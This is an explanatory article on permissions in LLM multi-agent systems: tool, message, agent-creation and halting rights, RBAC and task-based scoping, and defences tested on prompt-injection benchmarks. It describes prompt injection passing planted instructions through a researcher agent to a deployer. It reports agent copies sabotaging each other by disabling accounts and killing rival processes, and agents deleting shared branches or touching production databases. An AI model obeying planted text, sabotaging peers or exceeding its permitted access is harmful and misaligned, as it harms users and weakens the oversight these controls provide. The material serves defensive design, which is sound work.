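# Role-based permissions in LLM agent systems: tools, messages, subordinate agents and the authority to halt

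## LLM agents, their tools and the four kinds of permission

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot open a file, send an email or stop another program. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with software that carries out some of what the model writes. Some systems put several agents to work on one task and give each a role, such as planning, writing code or checking the result. Role-based permissions are rules that set what the agent in each role may do. The four kinds limit which tools an agent may use, which other agents it may exchange messages with, whether it may create or direct further agents, and which agents it may halt.

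### How text becomes action

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains step by step how it works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. A tool is a function, service or program that the agent can call, and the list gives each tool's name, description and arguments. Codex's shell tool, for instance, takes a command to run on the user's computer and, optionally, a directory and a time limit.

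The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. The request is only text in a fixed format. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model's output names the shell tool and gives a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model writes a message to the user and requests no more tool calls.

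So the model never touches the file itself. Every action passes through conventional software, which can block it by leaving a tool off the list or by rejecting a call when it arrives. This makes it possible to enforce permissions on a component whose output nobody can fully predict, but it also leaves room for gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, the restricted environment in which shell commands run, covers only the shell tool. Tools that the user connects from outside servers need their own safeguards.

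*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian Government, defines a multi-agent system as one in which more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Two agents may be linked by messages or by a file that one writes and the other reads. Running copies of the same design count as separate agents because each works from its own context, meaning the text available to it at that moment.

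Early LLM agent systems such as AutoGPT, BabyAGI and MetaGPT appeared in 2023. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) describes how they break the user's goal into smaller tasks and give each to a specialised agent with its own role and tools. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports on a much larger team of 1,000 agents, which reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools and a shared database. But few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents to one another. The main exception was programming, where commercial products start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

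Starting a subordinate agent can itself be a tool call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the checks in the company's programming agent, lists starting a subordinate agent with shell commands and web fetches among the actions that a second model reviews before they run. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a prompt and return a result, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers.

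The four permissions are worth distinguishing because their effects differ greatly, even though all of them could be seen as permission to make a tool call. An ordinary tool call changes a file or a database. A message changes what another agent reads and may change how that agent uses permissions the sender lacks. Creating an agent adds a holder of permissions to the system, and halting an agent removes one.

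### The 2023 model

An early explicit statement of all four comes from Talebirad and Nadiri (2023), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They describe a system as a graph G(V, E). The vertices V are the agents and the tools, which they call "plugins", the usual word in 2023. The edges E are the channels between an agent and a tool or between two agents. Each agent is a tuple, an ordered list of five properties (L, R, S, C, H):

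- L is the language model, including its settings.
- R is the role, meaning the agent's responsibilities.
- S is the state: what the agent currently knows and what it is working on.
- C is true or false, and it records whether the agent may create new agents.
- H is the set of agents that this agent has the authority to halt.

Each tool is also a tuple, (F, C, U). F is the set of things the tool can do, and U is the set of constraints on its use. C has a different meaning here and stands for the tool's configuration, such as the access keys for an outside service. Each message consists of content, an action (a task assignment, a report, a request) and metadata such as the sender and the time.

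In this scheme, an agent may use a tool if an edge joins them, within the limits in U, and may send messages to another agent if an edge joins the two. C covers the creation of new agents, whose properties and connections must be subsets of their creator's. H covers halting. The target stops and waits when it receives a halt signal.

The permission to create agents, C, is coarser than the permission to halt them, H. C is a single yes or no, so an agent that may create one helper may create any number, while H lists each agent that may be halted. Talebirad and Nadiri recognise the danger of unlimited creation and suggest a separate module that tracks computing resources and can block new agents when usage nears a threshold.

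A less obvious gap in the tool permission is that F and U belong to the tool, not to the pairing of a tool with an agent. The example constraints (computing resources, types of input, kinds of output) do not depend on which agent is calling. If one agent should only read a code repository while another should also change it, the simplest way to express that is to list the repository as two tools, one for reading and one for writing. The tuple also has no slot for the right to direct an existing agent. An assignment is just a message with "task assignment" in its action field, and any agent with a channel to another could send one.

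The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments. Talebirad and Nadiri apply their scheme to existing systems, including Auto-GPT, whose main agent they model as able to create other agents and halt any of them. They also apply it to two imagined systems, a courtroom and a software team with eight roles. They name a tool for seven of the team's roles and conversation partners for most of the eight, but they do not state which roles may create or halt agents. They also do not specify what software would enforce the permissions, for example by preventing agent 4 from halting agent 5 when H allows only agent 3 to do so.

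### A team of five

A smaller software team can illustrate all four permissions. The lead divides the job and assigns the parts. The researcher searches the web, the coder writes and tests the program, and the deployer releases it to production, the live system that customers use. The watcher reads the logs, a running record of what the other agents do, and can stop those agents.

| Agent | Tools | Messages | Creation | Halting |
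|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Task list | All four others | Yes | None |
| Researcher | Reads the web | Lead only | No | None |
| Coder | Edits files, runs tests | Lead only | No | None |
| Deployer | Releases to production | Lead only | No | None |
| Watcher | Reads logs | Lead only | No | Lead, researcher, coder, deployer |

The lead has a channel to each of the other four agents, but they have no channels to one another. If the coder does not understand something in the researcher's findings, it has to ask the lead. In Talebirad and Nadiri's notation, C (whether an agent can create other agents) is true only for the lead, and H (the list of agents it can halt) is empty for every agent except the watcher. The watcher's list is fixed, so if the lead creates a sixth agent, the watcher cannot halt it until somebody adds it to the list.

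The watcher resembles the "Supervisor Agent" that Talebirad and Nadiri propose, which reviews recent activity and halts an agent that is stuck in a loop or has drifted off its task. They would also let the lead halt agents, because they think any agent that creates others needs that authority. Separating the power to create agents from the power to halt them makes it easier to see what each one does.

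The table follows the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system holds only the permissions its task needs. Reid and colleagues list this among the practices that organisations have long applied to people and can extend to agents. They also list separation of duties, which prevents any single actor from both initiating and approving a consequential action. The split between coder and deployer is a modest version of this, since the agent that writes the code has no tool for releasing it.

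### What the limits are for

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, judged that most of the risk to organisations at that time came from unreliable models rather than deceptive ones. Anthropic's log of incidents with its own programming agent includes examples of such errors. In one incident, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a shared server. In another, it attempted migrations (changes to how a database stores its data) on a production database. In a case that Anthropic adapted from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents, which understand the goal but go further than the user would approve, from agents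 that misjudge what an action will affect.

Limits on tools are the main protection against both. A coder with no release tool is much less likely to release something by accident. Limits on creating agents also help, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes and so their judgements are not independent. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch.

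Limits on messages protect less against error, and they can cause harm. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In the team of five, every plan comes from the lead, and the coder and the researcher cannot compare findings without involving the lead.

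Halting a process can cut an error short if the watcher notices in time, but the halt can itself be a mistake. An engineer at Anthropic left an agent running in an endless loop, and the agent accidentally issued a command that killed the loop. Stopping the loop was not part of its job, but it could run shell commands, which can stop programs. A broad enough tool therefore grants other permissions, whatever the other columns of the table show.

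The second reason for limits is hostile input. Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads instructions in a web page or file, for example, and wrongly treats them as instructions to itself. This can happen because, in the loop that Bolin describes, the harness appends whatever a tool returns to the same prompt that holds the user's request, so the attacker's text and the user's text reach the model as one sequence. Messages in the prompt carry labels that mark how much weight they should have (system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order), but the model still has to apply the weighting and can get this wrong.

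In the example team, the researcher is the most exposed agent because it reads pages that anyone could have written. It has no tool that changes anything, so it cannot damage the production system directly, but it could copy a planted instruction into its report, and the lead could then pass that instruction to the deployer as an assignment. The message column therefore matters about as much as the tool column for hostile input. Routing everything through the lead gives the designers one place to check what passes between agents, but it also means that a failure of the lead can affect every agent. If the lead were deceived, its right to create agents would widen the damage, because the new agents would start work on the attacker's instructions. The watcher is also exposed, since logs can contain text from outside, and a deceived watcher could halt the whole team.

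A model may also pursue the wrong aim without any attacker. When the Claude 4.6 series was current, Anthropic listed this as a possible cause of dangerous actions but said it did not see it in practice. An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 comes closer to an example. Three copies of one model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon took one another for saboteurs and began to sabotage each other. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes. Each model was tested in 120 runs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

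These agents came into conflict because of their instructions and had no secret goals. The instructions did not call for sabotage, but administrative access to the shared machine made it possible, since an agent could use that access to effectively halt its rivals.

All four permissions matter for this third reason. Halting matters most directly because it is the remaining remedy when an agent will not correct itself, so in the table, no agent has the authority to halt the watcher. Permission to create agents comes next, because an agent that can start others may leave a successor running after it is halted. Limits on tools cap the damage an agent can do before it is halted, and limits on messages make it harder for agents to involve others.

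The reasons for limiting an agent's permissions also differ in how much a written instruction can help. An agent that merely makes mistakes may well follow a line in its prompt telling it to stay away from production systems. After a successful prompt injection, however, the agent is following someone else's instructions, and a model with the wrong aim may understand the instruction and disobey it. In those two cases, the limit has to be enforced outside the model.

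## Roles as job descriptions and roles as enforced permissions

People who build agent systems use the word "role" for two things. One is text in the prompt that tells the model what its job is, such as "You are the coder. Write and test the program, and leave releases to the deployer." The other is a set of permissions that the harness enforces regardless of the prompt, and an agent can have either kind of role without the other.

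Suppose the coder's prompt contains those sentences, but the harness offers all five agents the same tools. The coder then has a job description and no enforced role. It will probably leave releases alone, but if it makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction, the harness will carry out the release. Now suppose the prompt contains nothing about a job, and the harness accepts only calls that edit files or run tests. This coder cannot release anything, but it may well spend its time on the wrong work. (Role prompts also affect how well agents work together, which the section on costs covers.)

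In Talebirad and Nadiri's model, the role R is a job description, and other parts of the model set the permissions. Software for building agent teams has often let developers describe roles without enforcing permissions for them. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to secure agent design, noted that frameworks like CrewAI had not yet implemented role-based access control.

### Role-based access control

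Role-based access control (RBAC) is the formal version of roles as enforced permissions, and it is much older than LLM agents. An administrator grants permissions to roles, such as pharmacist, and then assigns people to those roles. When somebody changes jobs, the administrator changes one assignment instead of dozens of permissions. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the idea in 1992. According to *Role Based Access Control*, a history by the US standards agency NIST, RBAC became an American national standard in 2004 and was revised in 2012.

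The standard draws on Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, whose base model has four sets and two relations:

- U is the set of users. The paper treats them as people for simplicity but allows for autonomous agents.
- R is the set of roles, meaning job functions with some associated authority and responsibility.
- P is the set of permissions. Each one approves a kind of access to one or more objects, such as reading a file.
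- S is the set of sessions. In a session, one user acts with some or all of their roles active.
- UA ⊆ U × R is the user assignment, which pairs users with roles.
- PA ⊆ P × R is the permission assignment, which pairs permissions with roles.

A user can have many roles and a role many users, and the same holds for permissions and roles. The party that makes a request is traditionally called the subject, and here the subject is the session. Its active roles, roles(s), must be among those that UA pairs with its user. Its permissions are the union of what those roles provide:

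permissions(s) = ⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every r in roles(s)

Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of its juniors. A physician, for instance, inherits everything that a health-care provider may do. In the team of five, every agent except the lead may message the lead, so the designers could put that permission in a junior role called Member and let the other four roles inherit it. The coder's permissions then work out as follows:

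- UA pairs the coder with the role Coder, which is active in its session.
- PA pairs Coder with "edit files" and "run tests".
- Coder inherits "message the lead" from Member.
- The union is {edit files, run tests, message the lead}.

PA pairs "release to production" only with Deployer, so the harness rejects a release call from the coder.

Seniority in this sense means inheriting another role's permissions, not giving it orders. The lead directs the coder, but making Lead senior to Coder would let the lead edit files, which the team's permissions table does not allow. Sandhu and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a project supervisor would inherit access to test engineers' unfinished work. Their solution is a private role whose permissions the supervisor does not inherit.

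Two parts of the 1996 model need care when the user is an LLM agent. First, the model lets users choose which of their roles to activate, so a careful person can keep a powerful role off until it is needed. A prompt-injected agent could activate every role it has, so the harness has to make that choice. Second, creating an agent is an administrative act in this model, because it adds a member to U and a pair to UA. Ordinary permissions cover data and resources, while changes to U, R, UA or PA require administrative permissions, which only separate administrative roles can hold. A lead that can create agents is therefore partly a security administrator, which is easy to miss when a table lists the permission as a single "yes".

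The model also leaves out duties (obligations to perform tasks) because Sandhu and colleagues thought the topic needed more research. A role prompt consists largely of duties, so the two meanings of "role" describe different things, and an agent system usually needs both.

### Separation of duty

RBAC gives an exact form to separation of duty, the principle behind the split between coder and deployer. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines two versions, each with a set of roles and a number n of at least 2. Under static separation, no user may be assigned n or more roles from the set. A company might forbid anyone to hold three of its four purchasing roles. Under dynamic separation, a user may hold the roles, but no session may have n or more of them active at once. The paper's example is a person who is both a cashier and a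 cashier supervisor. To act as supervisor, the person has to drop the cashier role, which forces them to close the cash drawer.

For the team of five, the natural constraint is ({Coder, Deployer}, 2). The dynamic version would be too weak, because an agent with both roles could write code as Coder, drop that role, activate Deployer and release its own work without having both roles active at once. Closing the drawer settles the cashier's business before the supervisor's begins, but no similar step settles the code before the agent becomes Deployer. The team therefore needs the static version or a rule that checks who did the earlier steps. Sandhu and colleagues place control over sequences of operations outside RBAC, though they say other controls can build on RBAC.

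Static separation distinguishes users by their identifiers, so it fails if one individual has two, as Sandhu and colleagues warn. Giving each person only one identifier solves this for people, but what counts as one individual is less clear for agents. The coder and the deployer can have separate identifiers and still be copies of the same model. Ferraiolo and colleagues explain that separation is meant to make fraud and major errors impossible without deliberate collusion, ideally between people with different skills or divergent interests. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so separating them helps mainly when an injection reaches only one of them.

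An overly broad tool also defeats the constraint. If the coder's test tool accepts any shell command, the coder may be able to start a release without the deployer's role.

### Attributes, capabilities and per-task permissions

Roles are one of several ways to decide what an agent may do. The table applies four of them to the coder.

| Scheme | What the decision depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
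| Roles | The roles active in the session | Any agent in the Coder role may edit the repository |
| Attributes | Facts about the agent, the object and the circumstances | An agent may edit files of its own project, except during a release freeze |
| Capabilities | Possession of a token | Whichever agent holds this token may edit this file |
| Per-task permissions | The current task | Until the login bug is fixed, this agent may edit the login module |

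NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* defines attribute-based access control (ABAC) as checking each request against policies about the attributes of the subject and the object and about conditions such as the time. A role can be one of those attributes, so the guide describes RBAC as in some ways a special case of ABAC. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) describes the trade-off between the two. Working out a role structure can take months, but afterwards it is easy to see who may do what. Attribute rules are quick to set up, but finding out what one user may do can require running a large set of them.

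A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries permission to use it. UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy* give the example of a file descriptor, the handle an operating system gives a program for an open file. The descriptor determines whether the program may read the file, write to it or both, and a program cannot get access by guessing one.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that capability systems distinguish individual running programs, whereas systems based on lists of permitted users usually distinguish only broad groups of programs, such as everything running under one account. Two coder agents with identical prompts could therefore hold different capabilities without anyone defining a new role. The paper also shows that capabilities can be revoked, contrary to a common belief. The owner can hand out access to an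 intermediary that forwards requests to the resource, and later tell the intermediary to stop.

Per-task permissions have a simple formal definition in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025). One function maps a task t to the tools it needs, and another maps the task and each tool to the operations it needs. The permissions are all the resulting pairs:

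Π = { (tool, operation) : tool ∈ tools(t), operation ∈ operations(t, tool) }

The agent receives its permissions when the task starts and loses them when it ends. The schemes can also work together. For example, a harness could look up the coder's role, work out what the task needs and issue a capability that covers only those needs.

### Cases that strain a role

Two tasks under one role may need different access. Jin, Sandhu and Krishnan's *RABAC* gives the example of a hospital where doctors may read only their own patients' records. With roles alone, the hospital needs a separate doctor role for each patient, a problem known as role explosion.

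Agents raise the same difficulty at a finer scale. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a lead agent that had to check a reported boundary change against satellite images, survey data and legal documents. For the image analysis, the untrained model gave its subordinate the whole image directory and three tools for reading and searching it. After training on how to grant permissions, the model gave the subordinate only two images, one data file and the reading tool, and the task still succeeded. This is a single case, but it shows the limits of predefined roles. Someone defining an "image analyst" role beforehand could not have known which two images would matter, and would probably have granted access to the whole directory.

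A task may also change midway. Suppose the coder is fixing a login bug and finds the cause in the payment module. The coder can continue under the Coder role, since both modules are in the repository, but would be stuck with a permission for the login module only until somebody extended it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain that such changes are common because users typically state a goal and the agent chooses its operations as it learns more, so the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority. They distinguish a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation that can expand the grant. The coder's discovery is a good reason to approve access to the payment module, but it is not itself an approval. If it were, any text the agent read could widen its permissions.

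If the new task falls outside the role, the harness can switch roles. The NIST proposal includes functions for adding and dropping roles during a session. Dropping a role removes permissions, but everything the agent has read stays in its context. A subordinate agent it started earlier may also keep working under the old plan.

Roles fit even less well when one agent serves users with different rights. For example, an agent might answer questions from a salary database for both managers and interns. If the system treats the agent as the RBAC user, its permissions are the same whoever asks, and an intern can learn a manager's pay. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the organisation deploying an agent may give it tools that a particular user is not authorised to use. To prevent this, the harness can apply the RBAC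 rule that a session belongs to one user for its whole life. It can open a separate session for each person and allow only what both the agent's role and that person's rights permit. Each session also needs its own context, or figures that the agent read for a manager could appear in its answer to an intern.

### Whether roles are too coarse for agents

Auth0's *Access Control in the Era of AI Agents*, an article by a company that sells access-control software, argues that an agent's role can change from moment to moment. A request that begins with reading may turn into one that needs write access. Teams then have to switch roles constantly or grant one oversized role that covers everything. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, makes a fuller case against relying on roles. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

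1. A role must include every permission that any of its tasks needs.
2. Most tasks need only some of those permissions.
3. A permission that the agent holds without needing it can still do damage, through error or prompt injection.
4. Splitting roles until each one fits a single task produces too many roles to manage.
5. Organisations accepted broad roles for employees because they could not work out permissions task by task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can do this.
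6. Permissions for agents should therefore follow the task instead of the role.

The claims about unneeded permissions are hard to dispute. The severity of role explosion depends on how many conditions matter. Ten yes-or-no conditions could require up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 roles. Noyan tested whether software can reliably work out what a task needs.

The test used 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments, each labelled with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15. Riskier permissions counted up to three times as much as safe ones. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions they would have had if granted everything. Adding a classifier, a small language model that predicts the necessary permissions from the task description, raised this to 84.4%. But the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of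 the 100 tasks set aside for testing, and the 84.4% includes permissions withheld by mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small classifier.

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to be missing a necessary permission and an average precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) of at least 0.90. Neither model met it at any of the six settings tried. The comparison may also put roles at a disadvantage, since a role for a whole department is much broader than a role like Coder or Deployer.

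The main reply is that roles should set the outer limit on permissions, and task rules should narrow it. Kuhn and colleagues proposed this for human users in 2010. A user gets only the permissions that both the active roles and the rules allow, so a rule can remove a permission but never add one. This also reduces role explosion. If four of the ten conditions are stable and six change often, the designers need at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules. Jin and colleagues formalized the proposal. In their model, the hospital needs only one doctor role and a filter that checks whether the record belongs to one of the doctor's patients.

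The coder shows why the outer bound is worth keeping. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the report of the login bug, and a classifier that reads the report concludes that the task requires a release to production:

- The role provides {edit any file, run tests, message the lead}.
- The task rule allows {edit the login module, run tests, message the lead, release to production}.
- The intersection is {edit the login module, run tests, message the lead}.

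The task rule narrowed the coder's access to files, and the role blocked the release. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker has altered the task description, so the tested design keeps the role limit. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead backs up the permissions for each task with global rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on sending data out over the network in response to injected content.

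This reply accepts the first five steps of the argument and rejects only the conclusion that task permissions should replace roles. It is weak when a legitimate task needs access outside the role. The intersection excludes that access, so somebody has to approve an exception or widen the role, and repeated widening leads back to the oversized role that Auth0 describes. Auth0 also quotes advice from OWASP, a software security organisation, to use several agents when tasks need different levels of access, each with the least privilege its task requires. If the lead creates an agent for a single task and the agent stops when the task ends, its role and its task permissions can be identical. The lead then has the difficult job of choosing the right permissions for every agent it creates.

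## Permission to use tools

The permissions table for the team of five gives the deployer one tool, "Releases to production". That entry does not specify which version the deployer may release, whose account the release runs under, or whether anyone has to test the code first. A full tool permission has five levels that designers can set separately. A separate table shows these levels for a release tool that takes two arguments, a version number and the name of a service.

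| Level | What it settles | Rule for the release tool |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Whether the tool appears in the agent's prompt | Only the deployer's prompt lists it |
| Calling | Whether the harness accepts a call to it | The harness accepts calls from the deployer only |
| Arguments | Which values the call may contain | The version is the one the user named, and the service is the login service |
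| Credentials | Whose access rights the call uses | The call uses a token that covers only the login service and expires after an hour |
| Order | What must have happened earlier | The tests have passed on this version |

### How the levels come apart

An agent can see a tool that it is not allowed to call. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, reports that in the plan mode of Google's Gemini CLI, the model sees all the tools but can use only the read-only ones. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that in Claude Code, a rule denying a tool by its bare name removes the tool from the model's context, while a rule denying only certain calls leaves the tool visible and blocks those calls.

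An agent that can see a tool it cannot use yet can plan for the step that needs it. Hiding tools saves context, because a long tool list can fill up to 90% of it. *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which showing a model only the tools it needed at each step cut the text per step by about 95%. But hiding a tool does not block it. A tool call is text, so a model that finds the release tool's name in a README file can still write a call to it, and the harness has to reject that call.

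The credentials matter because the outside service usually relies on them alone. If the release tool runs under an administrator's account, the production system will accept any action the administrator could take, and only the harness can block it. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, recommends keeping reusable credentials away from the model. A trusted gateway adds a short-lived credential to the call after it passes the permission check.

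Default settings can undo role-based limits on tools. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people reach through messaging apps, and one installation can run several agents. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools*, each agent has its own store of logins, but an agent without a login for some service can use the main agent's. A deployment agent without its own login could therefore release software under the main agent's identity, which nobody meant to give it.

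### One decision, step by step

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, publish the full procedure by which their harness decides on a tool call. The result is to allow the call, deny it or ask a person. Each rule has conditions on the tool's name, the arguments and the state of the run, and it applies when all three hold:

match(rule, call, state) = q_name(call) ∧ q_arguments(call) ∧ q_state(state)

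The three conditions correspond to the calling, argument and order levels. Say the deployer asks to release version 4.2 of the login service. The harness first discards malformed calls and calls to unknown tools, and then works through these steps:

1. **Built-in safety checks.** The harness denies a few kinds of action under all circumstances. A release is not one of them.
2. **Read-only mode.** If the run is in this mode, the harness denies every tool that lacks a "read-only" mark. This run is not.
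3. **Denials for this run.** Any match means refusal. The designers have barred releases of the payment service today, which does not affect the login service.
4. **Rules of the host**, the application that Agentao runs inside. The first matching rule decides. Here it is "ask before any release", so the harness asks a person and the procedure ends.
5. **Rules of the current mode.** Again the first match decides, but this call never gets that far.
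6. **The tool's own default.** The harness asks a person if the tool carries a "needs confirmation" mark. Otherwise it allows the call.

If the person declines, the harness sends the model a message that the call did not run, with an instruction not to attempt the same thing by other means.

The first three steps can only refuse a call, and no later rule can override a refusal. Jin and colleagues chose this order so that a broad permission cannot cancel a restriction set for one task. From the host's rules onwards, a matching rule can also allow the call, and the order within the list matters. If the host had written "allow all the deployer's tools" above "ask before any release", the second rule would never take effect.

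Agent products check permission rules in different orders. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Docker's agent software checks deny, then allow, then ask. A tool call that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule therefore waits for a person's approval in Claude Code but can go ahead without it in Docker. Someone who copied rules from Claude Code to Docker could lose an approval step without noticing.

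The last step is Agentao's weak point. The published algorithm allows any call that no rule covers unless the tool is marked as needing confirmation, although the paper calls the procedure conservative and says that unclear cases end in refusal. A new release tool without that mark would run. The read-only check depends on a similar mark. The paper acknowledges that such tool descriptions can be incomplete, out of date or manipulated, and it reports no measurements of how often the harness decides correctly.

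In one of the paper's examples, an agent answers customers' support tickets, and the harness lets it send a reply only if the call's "confidence" argument is at least 0.9. Another weakness of this example is that the model fills in that argument itself, so a prompt injection could get it to write 0.95 and pass the check. The release tool would have the same problem if it took "tests passed" as an argument. The harness should look up the test result in its own records, which is why order needs a level separate from arguments.

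### OpenClaw's eight filters

OpenClaw works out which tools an agent has before the model takes its first turn. Its documentation from November 2026 lists eight filters, in this order:

1. the tool profile, a ready-made list such as "coding" or "messaging"
2. a profile specific to the model's provider, such as OpenAI
3. the global allow and deny lists
4. the global lists for the provider
5. the agent's own lists
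6. the agent's lists for the provider
7. the lists for agents that run in a sandbox
8. the lists for subordinate agents

OpenClaw gives an agent only the tools that pass all eight of its filters, which is the intersection T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ T₈, where Tᵢ is the set of tools that filter i allows. No filter can therefore restore a tool that an earlier one removed, and a deny entry always overrides an allow entry. If an allow list leaves the agent with no tools, OpenClaw stops before it sends the prompt, which exposes the configuration mistake. Settings within a single filter can still widen access. For example, an agent's own profile replaces the global profile, so a support agent can have messaging tools that the global coding profile lacks.

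The order of the filters doesn't affect their intersection, which makes this scheme easier to reason about than a list in which the first match wins. But the filters have to run after all the tools have been added. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), a security advisory from April, describes a fault in which OpenClaw added some bundled tools after the filtering, so an agent could keep a tool that the operator had denied. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.4.20.

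*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) warns that OpenClaw's many scopes and precedence rules make its policies hard to understand. Users may then weaken a protection or write a rule that does not do what they meant, and an audit can miss the mistake because the software is following the rule correctly. OpenClaw's documentation describes the same layers as eight filters on one page and as five layers on another.

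### Rules drawn from the user's task

OpenClaw's filters determine which tools an agent can use, but the right arguments for a tool call depend on what the user asked for. A rule written in advance cannot specify, for example, that today's release should be version 4.2. Two systems from 2026 address this problem in different ways.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, have a separate LLM turn the user's request into a list of permissions before the agent starts. This LLM sees only the request and a reviewed list of tools, so text planted in a web page or email cannot reach it. The paper calls each permission a capability. Unlike the tokens that programs pass around in older capability systems, it is a record that the harness keeps. It names a tool, the tool's type of effect and the number of times the agent may use it, and it sets one of three conditions on each argument:

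- **Attested:** the value must be exactly the one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- **Derived:** the value must come from the output of a particular tool during this session.
- **Free:** the agent may choose the value.

For the request "release version 4.2 of the login service", both arguments are attested and the number of uses is one. If the user instead asks for "the version that passed last night's tests", the version is derived from the test report. A release call then fails until the agent has read the report, so the condition on the argument also enforces an order. Ordinary software checks every call:

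allow = (right stage) ∧ (tool and effect match) ∧ (arguments match) ∧ (uses left > 0)

The harness reserves a use before carrying out the call. It restores the use only after confirming that the action did not happen, so an unclear failure cannot lead to a second release. If the agent needs a step that is missing from the original list, another LLM reviews the proposed call and can add a capability for it.

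Zhang and colleagues' ActGov has three layers of rules, most of which are prepared before deployment. Hard invariants apply to every task. For the release tool, an invariant could forbid releasing a version that only an untrusted web page had named. Procedural obligations require an extra step before a doubtful action, such as approval if it is unclear where an argument came from. Only the third layer, task permissions, comes from the user's prompt.

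An LLM drafts ActGov's rules from tool specifications, harmless tasks and records of earlier attacks. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for a case that the rules would permit but a safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the LLM revises the rules. Administrators review the final set. While the agent runs, an LLM fills in a fixed form about each call, recording details such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and ordinary software applies the rules to the form. The solver's guarantee covers only the rules, so if the LLM wrongly records a planted value as the user's own, a rule that the solver has checked can still permit the call.

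### What the tests found

Both papers measured attack success, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal came about, and the share of user tasks that the agent completed. They used several collections of test cases:

- **AgentDojo** plants instructions in material such as emails and web pages.
- **ASB** also plants them in the agent's stored memory.
- **MCPTox** hides them in tool descriptions.
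- **AgentLAB** spreads an attack over many steps.
- **AgentDyn** contains tasks in which the agent has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties while ignoring planted ones.

The table gives percentages without and then with each defence. The ToolFence results are for the model Qwen3-max and the ActGov results for DeepSeek-v4-pro.

| System | Test | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
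|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | 21.2 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 64.3 | 55.2 → 62.1 |
| ToolFence | ASB | 40.2 → 4.2 | 71.5 → 67.2 | 46.3 → 48.4 |
| ToolFence | MCPTox | 38.1 → 6.1 | 67.2 → 65.4 | 43.4 → 56.2 |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB | 76.3 → 29.4 | 62.4 → 61.1 | 35.1 → 50.3 |
| ActGov | AgentDojo | 6.1 → 0.0 | 87.8 → 75.5 | 83.9 → 71.3 |
| ActGov | AgentDyn | 8.6 → 0.7 | 76.7 → 60.0 | 72.9 → 51.1 |

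In the table, ToolFence helped agents finish their tasks under attack, while ActGov blocked a fair amount of legitimate work to stop attacks that mostly failed even without it. The models and test cases differ, so the table does not show which system is better.

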